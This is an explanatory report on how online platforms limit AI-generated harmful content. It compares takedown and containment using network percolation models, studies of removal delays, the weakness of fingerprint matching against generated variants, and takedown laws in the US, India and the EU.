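# Containment and takedown of AI-generated harmful content on networks

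## How content spreads on a network, and the two ways to stop it

Online platforms have two basic ways to limit the damage from harmful material that users post: takedown and containment. Takedown means deleting an item, or the account or group of accounts that posts it. Containment means leaving the content or accounts in place but limiting how far the content can spread. If Facebook deletes a fake video in which a well-known banker recommends a fraudulent investment, that is takedown. If a messaging app lets people forward the same video to no more than five chats at a time, that is containment. Everybody who already has the video keeps it, but it spreads more slowly. Platforms can also contain an item in other ways, such as placing it lower in people's feeds (downranking).

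Both practices are older than generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a short written instruction. Generative AI makes harmful material faster and easier to produce. If a platform deletes someone's fake video, that person can generate a new version, called a variant, in minutes, and software that looks for copies of the old one may miss it. One person can also post hundreds of items a day from dozens of accounts. Deleting items one at a time was already slow when each took an afternoon to make, so it is now an open question which method works better, and for which material. Part of the answer comes from mathematics that epidemiologists and physicists developed to describe the spread of disease.

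### Accounts, links and cascades

Network theory describes a platform as a set of nodes and the links between them. On a social platform, the nodes are accounts, and a link is anything that lets one account's posts reach another, such as a follow, a friendship or membership of the same chat. A node's degree, written k, is the number of links it has.

Accounts on a network form clusters. A cluster is a set of accounts with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network, such as the fans of one football club or a few hundred people who repost the same conspiracy theories to one another. Online communities are the groups, pages and channels that a platform provides, such as a Facebook Page or a Telegram channel. A cluster may include several of these communities, and it may have no name or page of its own. A bridge is a link or account that joins two clusters. Bridges carry a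 lot of traffic relative to their number. *Effects of weak ties on epidemic predictability on community networks*, a study of how epidemics cross between clusters, cites earlier work in which the reach of a piece of information dropped sharply as researchers gradually removed the links between clusters.

A seed is a first posting from which content may spread, and the shares that descend from it make up a cascade. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares that one share causes. If 100 shares of a video lead directly to 60 more, R is 0.6. Those 60 lead to about 36, the 36 to about 22, and the cascade dies out. If 100 shares lead to 150, R is 1.5, and the number of new shares grows at each step until too many people have already seen the video.

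Epidemiologists also use R for diseases, and some of their remedies resemble those of the platforms. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) lists two measures that closely resemble containment, isolating the sick and limiting contact between people in general (social distancing). It also describes herd immunity, in which immune people protect those around them who lack immunity, because a carrier seldom meets anyone who can catch the disease. Similarly, a platform only has to block enough shares to bring R below 1 to stop a cascade. That means blocking slightly more than half of shares at R = 2 and slightly more than three quarters at R = 4.

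### How much synthetic content there is

Nobody has a full count of AI-generated videos, but there are good partial ones. In *Measured from the feed*, a study of the environmental footprint of AI video, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) added up the generation counts that six providers publish and got about 6.2 billion videos a year. One service, Grok Imagine, accounts for about 3.8 billion of them. Because other providers publish nothing, the researchers model a range of 6.2 to 9.5 billion for 2026. It is unknown how many of these videos reach a social platform.

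TikTok has put an AI label on more than 3 billion videos, according to a Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*. TikTok also removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, though some of them may not have posted AI material.

The label count is hard to interpret because it depends on what a platform treats as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 27 platforms' policies, reports that TikTok's definition covers anything machine learning has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only works where AI did all or most of the production. A clip lightly retouched with AI could therefore count on TikTok but not on Pixiv. Labels also miss material whose makers do not declare it and whose files carry no watermark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, found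 AI labels on an average of 9% of the posts returned by its searches for risk-related keywords, but the true share is unknown.

Much of this material is merely bad. It is usually called "slop", which the Cambridge Dictionary has since 2025 defined as online content of very low quality, especially when AI made it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a 60-second AI video in which a cat in ragged clothes leaves her poor husband for a rich white cat with a car. It had 186.5 million views. The video may waste viewers' time, but it defrauds nobody. Slop like this does its damage by volume, when it crowds out other content. Platforms have reasons to tolerate it, since several of them pay creators according to how many views they get, as Li and Banks point out. Platforms do sometimes remove it in bulk. Spotify took down 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12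 months, according to Fortune's *1 million people clicked LinkedIn AI slop* (2026).

Harmful synthetic content differs from AI slop, though the same tools produce both. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that its annotators found realistic sexual content, fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and deepfakes (synthetic likenesses of real people) within longer compilation videos. The two categories overlap, since an account that posts cat videos for money can switch to miracle cures the next day. TikTok seems to recognise this. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reported that the company would test detection of accounts that post AI spam about politics, financial advice and medicine, where low quality can itself do harm.

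There is some evidence that false synthetic material also attracts more attention than other falsehoods. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) sorted misinformation posts by type and called a post viral if its combined retweets, likes and replies were in the top 1% for that month. It then divided each type's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts, so a result of 1 means that a type goes viral at the same rate as the posts overall. AI-generated images scored 1.56 on average and AI-generated videos 1.25, the highest of any type in both cases. This does not show that AI was the cause, since people may simply use AI for the more sensational stories. Likes and replies are also a looser measure of spread than shares. Still, the result suggests that a platform should not assume a low R for this material just because most of what AI tools produce gets little attention.

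### Two kinds of harm, and what to count

Some content does harm roughly in proportion to its views. A false report about a polling station does a little damage if a hundred people read it and a lot if a million do. Investment scams work the same way, since a roughly constant fraction of viewers will fall for them. For content like this, containment that prevents 95% of the views prevents about 95% of the harm, so it hardly matters that the item still exists somewhere.

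Other harms last as long as any copy survives. The clearest case is a sexual image of a real person, made without that person's consent. The subject has to live with the fact that the image can be found, that a stranger may have saved it, and that somebody may send it to an employer in five years. Downranking changes none of this. The harm has a fixed part, which remains while any copy exists, and a part that grows with the audience. Containment can reduce only the second part, so if the fixed part is large, no amount of containment makes up for leaving the image online.

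If harm continues as long as any copy survives, the measure is the number of copies, and the target is zero. Three measures are common for harm that grows with views. Impressions are the number of times people see the content, reach is the number of different people who see it, and prevalence is its share of the items in people's feeds. If 1,000 people each scroll past 300 items, 3 of which are the same scam video, the video has 3,000 impressions, a reach of 1,000, and a prevalence of 1% among those people.

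Uploads can be a poor guide to any of these. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, has published figures for prevalence itself. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests* explains that Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past on five platforms. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports that, between April and June 2026, 41% of posts longer than 250 words on LinkedIn were fully AI-generated, compared with 29% on X and 13% on Reddit. For posts of 50 to 250 words, the figures were 30%, 9% and 3%. People who install an AI detector are not typical users, and Pangram has an interest in large numbers. Still, measuring what users see is the right approach, because a platform could delete millions of posts that nobody was going to see without changing these percentages.

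### The percolation threshold

Whether a seed dies out or reaches a large part of a network depends on how readily people pass the content on and how the network's links are arranged. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, relates these two factors. It is named after water seeping through porous material, and *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a stone in a tub of water. Any two neighbouring pores have some probability of being joined by a passage. If that probability is low, the water gets a little way in and stops. Above a critical value, a connected path suddenly appears through the whole stone, and the water reaches the core.

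Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* showed that a large family of epidemic models is exactly equivalent to this problem. Content passes along a link when a share by the account at one end leads to a share by the account at the other, which happens with probability T. If we mark each link along which the content would pass, the cascade from any seed is the set of accounts reachable from it through marked links alone. The model assumes that an account shares a given item only once, just as a patient who recovers from measles cannot catch it again.

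Consider a network where links fall at random between accounts, so that they are spread fairly evenly and most accounts have a number near the average, and let that average be 10. The seed passes the content along 10T of its links on average. Each account that receives it has, on average, 10 other links to pass it along. (One might expect 9. But following a link leads more often to well-connected accounts than to poorly connected ones, and on a random network this makes up exactly for the link already used.) So each share causes 10T further shares, and R = 10T. The average cascade, with the seed itself included, is then

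1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/(1 − 10T).

At T = 0.05 that gives 2, the seed and one more share. At T = 0.09 it gives 10. As T approaches 0.1 the sum grows without limit. This point, where R = 1, is the percolation threshold, the level of sharing above which a single seed can reach a large part of the network. Above it there is a giant component, a connected part that holds a sizeable fraction of all accounts however large the network is. Its size S solves the equation S = 1 − e^(−10TS), because an account stays outside the giant component only if none of its marked links leads into it.

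| Chance of passing along a link (T) | R | Average cascade from one seed | Share of accounts in the giant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 | none |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | grows with the network | 18% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | grows with the network | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | grows with the network | 80% |
| 0.30 | 3 | grows with the network | 94% |

The effect of any measure that makes people share less depends on how contagious the content already is. Cutting T by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, shrinks the giant component from 94% of accounts to 80%, which few people would notice. A smaller cut, from 0.11 to 0.09, eliminates it. A containment measure that has little effect on very contagious content may therefore work very well on content that was only just spreading.

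Even above the threshold, a seed may fail to take off. Newman found that a single seed takes off with probability S, which is also the size of the giant component, so at T = 0.2 about one seed in five dies out. Posting easily made variants raises the odds that at least one takes off. At T = 0.11 a single posting has only an 18% chance, but if someone posts ten variants that spread independently, the chance that at least one takes off is about 86%. Volume also matters below the threshold, where a thousand seeds at T = 0.09 yield about ten thousand shares in total without any of them going viral.

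Takedown and containment both lower T. In Newman's model T = 1 − e^(−rτ), where r is the rate at which content passes along a link and τ is the length of time during which it can. Takedown shortens τ, and containment reduces r. If r is 0.05 per hour and an item stays up for 10 hours, T is about 0.39, and on the network above R is nearly 4. If the platform deletes the item, and every share of it, two hours after each appears, T falls to about 0.095, just below the threshold. If the platform leaves everything up for the full 10 hours but slows sharing to a fifth, T falls to the same value. In this model, deleting content five times faster therefore has the same effect on T as cutting the sharing rate fivefold. Disabling accounts and disabling links are also nearly interchangeable if the platform picks them at random. Li and colleagues give the same threshold for both on random networks, so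 at R = 2 a platform has to disable half of the accounts or half of the links. The differences between the two strategies must come from how well a platform chooses its targets, which copies deletion misses, and how people respond.

### Why a few large accounts change everything

Real platforms do not have evenly spread links. Most accounts have few followers and some have millions. The number that counts is how many further links the content finds when it arrives at an account, and since it arrives by following a link, it lands on each account with a probability proportional to that account's degree. An account with 300 links is thirty times as likely to be at the end of a random link as one with 10, and once there the content has 299 ways onward. Averaging over this gives (E[k²] − E[k])/E[k] onward links, where E[k] is the mean of the degrees and E[k²] is the mean of their squares. R is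 T times that number, so the general threshold is

T = E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k]).

On the even network with mean degree 10, E[k²] is 110 and the formula gives a threshold of 10/100 = 0.1, as before. If the mean stays at 10 but E[k²] rises to 1,000, the threshold drops to 10/990, or about 0.01. A simple network can come close to this. If 99 of every 100 accounts have 7 links and the other has 307, the mean is 10 and E[k²] is about 990. At T = 0.05, content with an R of 0.5 on the even network has an R of almost 5 on this one, though the mean number of links is the same.

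Newman checked the formula against simulations of 10,000 outbreaks at a time on networks of 100,000 nodes with uneven degrees. For one such network, the formula gave a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32. The older assumption that everybody mixes with everybody at the same average rate gives 0.558, so a platform that relied on it would misjudge levels of sharing far above the real threshold as safe. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that if the fraction of nodes with k links falls off as k to the power −γ, with γ below 3, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows. On a very large platform with that kind of degree distribution, no realistic reduction in everybody's willingness to share would bring R below 1.

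This is less bleak than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a cascade that takes off on an uneven network need not involve most accounts. In the example with 307-link accounts, at T = 0.02, which is twice the threshold, about 81% of the large accounts are in the giant component by Newman's equations, but only 4.5% of accounts overall. Many more people would see the content, since the large accounts show it to their followers, but they would not pass it on. Second, the result depends on large accounts passing content along each of their links as readily as small ones do. Newman showed that if T is inversely proportional to an account's degree, so that somebody with 300 links passes an item to no more people than somebody with 10, no cascade can take off, whatever the distribution of links. Because the spread depends on a small number of large accounts, a platform that can find them and disable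 them or slow them down has a much easier task than one that acts on all accounts equally.

All of these formulas also assume that an account's contacts are rarely in contact with each other. In real clusters they often are, so many shares reach people who have already seen the item. The formulas therefore tend to overstate R inside tight clusters, and a platform would do better to measure R from actual cascades than to compute it from a table of degrees.

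### Feeds that need no links

Recommendation feeds break a more basic assumption of the network model, that content reaches an account only through its links to other accounts. On TikTok or YouTube Shorts, software picks much of what people watch from accounts they do not follow. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account with no friends, follows or history and recorded the first 500 videos it received. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* classed 294 of them (59%) as AI slop. The same test on a new YouTube account found 104 of 500 (21%) on the Shorts feed. These percentages deserve little weight, because Kapwing tested only one account per platform and used its own judgement of what counts as slop. But the accounts received videos without having any links, which the network model does not allow.

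On a platform of this kind, cutting links between accounts leaves the main channel, the feed, open. Treating the feed as one node linked to everybody stretches the model to fit, but the threshold is then close to zero and that node is the only thing worth controlling. R is easier to apply here than the threshold formula because it is the average number of further shares that one share causes through any channel, so it can be split into parts. If each share of a video causes 0.5 further shares through follower links and another 0.6 because likes and shares prompt the feed to show the video to strangers, R is 1.1 and the video spreads, although it would die out through either channel alone. A platform could stop it by acting on the feed, the links or both.

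How well the network model applies also depends on the content. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* found that the early rate of spread predicted well which retweet cascades would grow large, assuming that retweets pass from person to person along follower links. The same paper argues that hashtags depend more on broadcasting, which may be why early spread did little to predict their success. The percolation model should work well for messaging apps without a feed, such as WhatsApp, but it is at best a partial explanation of how content spreads on a short-video app.

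### Content that needs several exposures

The model also assumes that one exposure can be enough, which is true for a disease and probably for a lurid picture. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that much social behaviour is different, and that people join a strike, adopt an untried technology or repeat an unlikely story only after contact with two or more others who have already done so. They called this complex contagion, as opposed to simple contagion, where one source is enough. Hearing a rumour five times from the same person counts as one source. One reason they give for such behaviour is credibility, since a story that comes from several people seems less likely to be one person's invention.

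Under simple contagion, a single link between two clusters is enough to carry content across, and a few such links can let content reach everyone in a network of otherwise separate clusters. Under complex contagion, a single link is not enough, because the person at the far end hears from only one source. Centola and Macy therefore measure a bridge by its width, the number of ties it contains, as well as by the distance it spans. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the first decade of this research, adds that a network with too few wide bridges can block complex contagions entirely. If this account were complete, a platform could easily contain any content that spreads this way by reducing each bridge to one link.

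Later work has shown that this is too optimistic. In the original model, people below the required number of sources never act, but Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) note in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that in field studies they often do. The researchers kept the rule that two sources normally trigger adoption but allowed a small chance of adoption after one. In a simulated ring of 1,000 people, a chance of less than 1% was enough to make long random ties speed up the contagion again. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, varied the chance of adoption both below and above the required number of sources. Random links reach more people and clustered links give more reinforcement, so either can be better at spreading a contagion. But clustered networks outperformed random ones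 by a margin of 5% in only 22% of cases, under the conditions that favoured clustering most. Their advantage shrank further when people had more neighbours or stayed influential for longer after adopting. A platform would therefore be unwise to leave narrow bridges open on the theory that harmful content needs wide ones.

The content that spreads furthest may also behave least like a complex contagion. *Case studies in network community detection* (2017) describes research in which viral memes moved between clusters much as an epidemic does, while unsuccessful ones stayed in the clusters where they started, as a complex contagion would. Early spread between clusters helped predict which memes would go viral. The percolation threshold should therefore best describe the content that platforms most need to stop.

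The direction a contagion travels over a bridge may also depend on its type. In the models of *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), simpler contagions cross bridges from the core of a network to its periphery, while more complex ones cross from the periphery to the core. A platform that watches only its large central accounts could therefore miss a demanding belief or practice spreading inward from small groups at the edge.

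Bulk generation is another reason for caution about complex contagion. Needing to hear a claim from several sources protects people only if those sources are really separate. One person with fifty accounts can generate fifty differently worded versions of a claim, and to someone who sees several of them, they look like independent confirmation. Deleting one post leaves the others in place, and limiting how far each post travels helps only if it keeps several of them from reaching the same person.

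## Removing individual items: speed, coverage and new variants

In the network model, takedown works by shortening the time an item can spread. Its effect depends on how soon the platform deletes an item after it appears and what fraction of harmful items the platform finds. Generative AI makes both fast deletion and wide coverage harder, because the platform has to find each new variant separately.

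### The steps of a takedown

Large platforms check much of what users upload before anyone else sees it. Software compares the item with stored examples of banned material, and classifiers (programs trained to recognise categories such as nudity or spam) estimate whether it breaks a rule. If the software finds a match or the estimated likelihood is high enough, the platform blocks the item. Otherwise the item goes live, and a person reviews it only if something draws attention to it, such as a complaint, a suspicious pattern of interactions or a sudden rise in popularity (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, 2023). The reviewer checks the item against the platform's rules, and sometimes against national law. If it breaks them, the platform deletes it and, ideally, stores a record of it and searches for copies.

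The number of reviewers limits removal less than one might expect. Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite 2020 estimates that Facebook had about 15,000 moderators who each handled 600 to 800 cases a day, or 9 to 12 million in total. The larger delay seems to come earlier, when harmful items are online but nobody has flagged them.

### How long illegal items stay online

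The best evidence on delays comes from the public database where platforms report their moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the time from posting to removal in the 2024 records where a platform gave illegality as its reason. They left out X because its records showed suspicious patterns. For each of the other platforms, they fitted a curve that assumes an item has the same chance of removal each day it is online.

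| Platform | Records of illegal items, 2024 | Fitted mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 |

The true averages are probably longer, since some items stay up far longer than the fitted curves predict. But these records cover only a small part of moderation. Platforms file more than 99% of their decisions in the database as breaches of their own terms, even where the item may also be illegal, and those decisions may come faster. YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright complaints, which make up 92% of its records and took 276 days on average, compared with 12 for hate speech. TikTok's averages ranged from one day for child endangerment, through six for non-consensual intimate images, to 54 for fraud, where each extra day online can bring new victims.

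Platforms report acting much faster once notified. In their 2024 transparency reports, most gave a median of under 24 hours between notice and action. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the item. This is an inference, because the database records when an item was posted and removed but not when the platform learned of it. The transparency reports also cover legal as well as illegal content. Still, the conclusion is likely, because the gap between one day and several weeks is so wide.

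Reporting can itself be an obstacle. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* cites an audit of X which found its reporting tools inadequate for non-consensual deepfakes.

### What the delays cost in a simulation

To find out how much these delays matter, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts joined by about 1.8 million follower links, derived from Twitter data. At each step, accounts post new messages or reshare messages from their feeds, favouring appealing, recent and popular ones. About one message in a hundred is illegal. Illegal messages face a constant chance of removal, which the researchers varied to produce mean delays from two hours to 739 days. They ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

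With a mean delay below about nine hours, removal cut the prevalence, reach and impressions of illegal content by 95 to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. The effect on prevalence faded more slowly and disappeared at about 46 days. The fitted delays for TikTok and Facebook fall between nine hours and 46 days, so removal has some effect there. Those for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube exceed 46 days, so in the model their removals made no significant difference to how much illegal content people had in their feeds.

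These results barely changed when the researchers varied the amount of illegal content, concentrated it among fewer posters, or replaced the Twitter network with an artificial one. Other assumptions matter more. When the simulated platform removes a message, it disappears from every feed at once, which amounts to perfect detection of copies. The model also gives illegal messages the same average appeal as legal ones. If illegal messages are more engaging, as AI-generated misinformation seems to be, the model understates the harm caused by delay. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that people do not follow, and it assumes that posters never change their behaviour when the platform removes content faster.

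### What removals achieved on Facebook

Goldstein and colleagues estimated how much engagement (likes, comments and shares) Facebook prevented by removing posts. They examined about two million posts by 2,551 US news publishers and influencers from the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and used similar posts on the same page to predict how much engagement each removed post would have received. In the weeks before the attack, removed posts stayed up for a median of 21 hours. Posts on Facebook collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, so these removals prevented only 21% of the posts' predicted engagement. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began to delete older posts too. Removing posts that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

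Facebook was slower to remove the posts that spread most widely. Of the 3,843 posts removed in the weeks before the attack, 61 had gone viral, and those 61 had collected 45% of all the engagement. They stayed online for an average of 31 hours, compared with 24 hours for all removed posts. Deleting a viral post prevented about 7,300 engagements, while deleting an ordinary post prevented about 150. A platform that reviewed posts in order of expected audience could therefore prevent much more engagement with harmful posts using the same number of reviewers.

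Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, found much the same in a calmer period. They followed 2.6 million Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023 and estimated that removals prevented 24 to 30% of the posts' predicted engagement. The typical post got half its engagement within three hours, and the most popular 1% of English posts received 58% of all engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Most of the removed posts were some form of spam. Edelson attributes the problem to Facebook's feed recommending posts faster than its moderators remove them. Faster removal or a slower feed would narrow the gap.

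Facebook's removals were less effective than the simulation would suggest for similar delays. In the simulation, removal after a one-day delay cut impressions by 60%, while removals on Facebook, with a median delay of 21 hours, prevented only 21% of engagement. One reason is probably that simulated messages circulate for longer than Facebook posts do. Another is that neither Facebook study could see posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and Goldstein and colleagues, who checked posts once a day, may also have missed some that appeared and disappeared between checks. These early removals prevent the most engagement, so the Facebook figures describe later removals and understate what the whole system achieves. The researchers also could not always tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted a post, although the patterns suggested that it was mostly Facebook.

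### Why late removal can still help

Schneider and Rizoiu are more optimistic. They model posts as a self-exciting process, in which each post prompts further posts at a rate that decays over time. Their main quantity, which they write n*, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly causes, which is R under another name. They assume that it is below 1, so the average cascade contains 1/(1 − n*) posts, as in the network model. If the platform deletes every harmful post a fixed time after it appears, each one directly causes a smaller number, m, and the average cascade shrinks to 1/(1 − m). The fraction of harmful posts avoided is

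(n* − m)/(1 − m).

The model was fitted to tweets from the second half of 2022 that used #climatescam or #americafirst (including its variant #americansfirst). For #climatescam, the median n* was 0.75, and a post produced half of its direct offspring in about 7.5 minutes. For #americafirst, the median n* was 0.44, and the same share took 14 minutes. Removing posts after 24 hours would prevent 29% of harmful posts for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst.

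Removal helps more with the more contagious topic because each prevented post would have had more descendants. Suppose removal prevents a tenth of direct offspring. At n* = 0.75, m is 0.675 and the average cascade falls from 4 posts to about 3.1, or by 23%. At n* = 0.44, the same cut in direct offspring shrinks the average cascade by only 7%. This is a good reason to send reviewers to the most contagious topics first.

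In the model, deleting a post after 24 hours still has an effect, even though half of the response arrives within minutes, because the response is assumed to decay as a power law with a long tail. Under this assumption, about 14% of the direct offspring of a #climatescam post arrive more than a day later. If the response decayed exponentially with the same half-life, practically none would. Northeastern University reports that the Facebook posts in Edelson's study received 83.5% of their engagement in the first 48 hours, leaving about a sixth for later, which gives some support for a long tail. But the model's estimate also assumes that the platform finds every harmful descendant within the same 24 hours, which would be difficult if many of them are new variants.

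### How fast removal has to be

The studies so far either assume that cascades die out on their own or measure how much engagement removal prevents. A platform that faces a growing cascade also needs to know how fast it must delete items to stop the growth. A simple model gives a rule. Suppose that each share, if left alone, would cause R further shares, and that the time between a share and each of the shares it causes averages g. The platform must find each share separately, because each is a new variant, and it deletes them after an average time d. Each potential reshare is then a race between the person who would share the item and the platform that would delete it. If both waiting times are random, and neither event becomes more or less likely in the next hour because of how long the item has been up, the reshare happens before removal with probability d/(d + g). The reproduction number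 therefore falls to

R × d/(d + g),

which is below 1 whenever d is less than g/(R − 1).

With an average gap of 6 hours, removal must average under 12 hours if R is 1.5, and under 3 hours if R is 3. A moderation team that contains ordinary spam could therefore fail to contain content that is twice as contagious.

This assumes that the platform eventually finds every variant. If it finds a fraction c of the variants and the rest stay up, R falls to R × (1 − c × g/(d + g)). For g = 6 hours, the table gives the longest average removal time that still stops growth.

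| R | Finds all variants | Finds 90% | Finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60 hours | 53 hours | 27 hours |
| 1.5 | 12 hours | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | 6 hours | 4.8 hours | impossible |
| 3 | 3 hours | 2.1 hours | impossible |

"Impossible" means that even instant removal would not bring R below 1. At R = 3, a platform has to catch more than two thirds of the variants, however quickly it removes them. For barely contagious content, speed and coverage can make up for each other over a wide range, but for very contagious content a platform needs both.

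The spread of removal times matters as well as the average. Suppose again that R = 1.5 and the gap is 6 hours, and that platforms take 12 hours on average to remove an item. If removal times vary at random, as in the formula, R falls to exactly 1. If a platform deletes every item exactly 12 hours after posting, R is 1.3 and the cascade grows. If it deletes half of the items after one hour and the other half after 23, R is 0.85 and the cascade dies out. Very fast removals account for most of the reduction in R, so automatic checks that catch half of the variants immediately can reduce it more than a shorter review queue that cuts the average by the same amount. The medians that platforms publish don't show this spread.

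Schneider and Rizoiu quote measured half-lives for posts of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A half-life is the time a post takes to get half its response. If these are a rough guide to the gap between shares, then under the rule at R = 1.5, removal would have to average no more than about 70 minutes on Twitter, 5 hours on Facebook, 2.4 days on Instagram and 25 days on YouTube. The fitted delays for illegal content were 31 days on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. The comparison is crude, since half-lives count likes and comments as well as shares, and the response has a longer tail than the formula allows. Still, all three delays would be too long even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. The result depends on the type of content, since YouTube's 12-day average for hate speech would be fast enough.

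### Matching copies, and why variants escape it

Removal is easier when people pass on the same file, because the platform needs to find only one copy and software can find the others. Suppose again that R is 1.5 and the gap is 6 hours. If the platform finds one copy after 24 hours and immediately deletes them all, the cascade ends after an average of about 19 further shares. If every share is a new variant and the platform takes an average of 24 hours to find each one, R falls only to 1.2 and the cascade keeps growing.

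The software that finds copies usually works with fingerprints, short codes computed from a file. The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the code completely. Platforms therefore also use perceptual fingerprints, which stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. One method shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records which square in each pair of neighbours is brighter, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. Compressing the picture or adding a small caption flips a few digits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. The platform keeps a list of fingerprints of banned pictures and blocks any upload whose fingerprint differs from one on the list in only a few digits. For video, it can do the same with a sample of frames.

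A newly generated variant defeats fingerprint matching. If a scammer asks for the same banker with the same message, but in a different office and with different lighting, the pattern of light and dark squares changes, and the new fingerprint may be as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. The platform could accept looser matches, but it would then block some innocent pictures. Suppose the digits in unrelated pictures' 64-digit fingerprints agree only by chance and the list holds a million banned pictures. If the platform allows 8 differing digits, about one innocent upload in 3,600 matches something on the list. If it allows 12, about one in five does. Longer fingerprints make accidental matches much rarer, but they don't help if the variant looks different.

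This leaves the platform with a few partial remedies. It can match the parts of a scam that are harder to change than the pictures, such as the web address or phone number given to victims. It can use classifiers, which recognise a type of content without needing a stored copy but make more mistakes. Where one person posts many of the variants, it can remove the linked accounts together.

### Legal deadlines

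Lawmakers have responded to slow removal mainly by setting deadlines, and the newest explicitly cover AI-generated material. The US Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images and videos within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this requirement on May 19, 2026. According to its announcement (FTC, 2026), the duty extends to "known identical copies". According to its guidance for businesses (FTC, 2026), the Act covers "digital forgeries", including those made with AI, and platforms may face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

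The duty to remove copies matches what fingerprints can do and has the same weakness. A second fake image of the same person in a different pose is not an identical copy, so the victim would presumably have to find it and file another request. The National Law Review describes the duty as making reasonable efforts to find known copies, and notes that a request must include enough information for the platform to contact the person. In practice, the Act therefore leaves most of the detection to victims.

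Enforcement so far has relied heavily on warnings. Before the deadline the FTC wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Alphabet and X, reminding them of their duties. It then warned 12 "nudify" websites, whose tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexualised image (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In September 2026 the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do if a platform misses the 48-hour limit. The Act's criminal provisions apply to people who post the images. In the first sentencing under the Act, James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026).

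India now requires platforms to comply with takedown requests from the authorities within three hours, according to Hairsine (2026) in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. The previous limit was 36 hours, and the new limit for non-consensual intimate images is two hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*. The rules took effect on February 20, 2026. They also expand platforms' duties to detect such material themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. These duties could matter more than the three-hour deadline because they apply before anyone has complained.

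The EU has moved away from fixed deadlines. Germany and Austria used to give platforms 24 hours to delete plainly illegal material and a week for less obvious cases. The DSA replaced these limits with a duty to act "expeditiously". Schneider and Rizoiu calculated their results for a 24-hour limit, which they took to be the EU rule, but Truong and colleagues point out that the DSA sets no precise deadline. France's Avia law also contained a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal content, but the country's Constitutional Council struck the law down in June 2020 because it endangered freedom of expression. The council argued that the competent authorities often need to assess whether content is illegal, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

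All of these deadlines start only when somebody complains. If most of the delay comes before the complaint, a platform can meet every deadline and still leave items up for weeks. A 48-hour rule would do little about content whose harm grows with views, even if somebody complained within a minute of posting, because a typical Facebook post reaches most of its audience within 48 hours. The rule suits intimate images better, because removing them late is still worthwhile.

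### Removing the wrong items

Pressure for speed also leads platforms to delete content they should have left up. Truong and colleagues warn that fines for missed deadlines encourage platforms to delete anything doubtful, since they can be penalized for leaving illegal items up but usually not for deleting legal ones.

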